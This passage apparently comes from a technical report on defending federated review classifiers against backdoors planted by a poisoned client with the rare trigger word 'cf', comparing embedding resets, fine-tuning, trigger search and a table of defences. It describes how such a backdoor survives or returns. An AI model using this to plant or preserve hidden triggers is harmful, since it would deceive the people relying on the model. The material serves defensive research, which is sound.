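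The server can also reset the embeddings of rare words to their values in a trusted starting model. It can find rare words by counting words in public text, so it doesn't need to know the trigger. If the attacker changed only the embedding of "cf", as in the method of Yang, Li and colleagues, this removes the backdoor. But other layers may still respond to the original embedding if the attacker trained the whole model on poisoned reviews. None of the studies above measured how well resetting works, so the tester has to compare the attack success rate before and after the reset.

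Resetting the weights of rare words can remove the backdoor, but it can return if the poisoned client is still taking part. In the toy classifier with ten clients, one reset at the end of training removes it, but five more rounds bring it back for the review that scores +3. Resetting after every round keeps the weight of "cf" from falling below −0.8, so the review stays positive. But the model also loses what it learned from honest clients about rare words, such as brand names and slang.

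Fine-tuning on clean reviews is less reliable for a rare trigger, since Kurita and colleagues' strongest attack often survived it. If a search has found the trigger, the defender can append it to positive reviews and train the model on them with their correct labels. In one of Li, Wu and Wang's tests, such reviews stopped a poisoned client from planting a backdoor, but they were used from the start of training, so the test doesn't show that they can remove an existing backdoor.

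### What each method needs

| Method | What the defender needs | Who has it in a federation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stage screening | The client's own training text | Every client, though small ones may have too little |
| Keyword identification | All the training text and an LSTM trained on it | Nobody |
| ONION | Incoming reviews and a language model | The service, but running it on a phone may be slow |
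| Deleting the suffix | Incoming reviews and an independent classifier to sort the alarms | The service |
| Trigger search | The model's weights and some positive reviews | The server, using public reviews |
| CLIBE | The weights of a transformer, general text and some sound models for tuning | The server, using public text and models it trained itself |
| Tracing clients | Saved individual updates and one triggered text | The server, but not under secure aggregation |
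| Retraining | A list of the poisoned texts or clients | The server, if tracing worked |
| Resetting embeddings | Trusted starting embeddings and word counts from public text | The server, if it trusts the starting model |
| Fine-tuning | Clean labelled reviews and preferably the trigger | The server, using public reviews |
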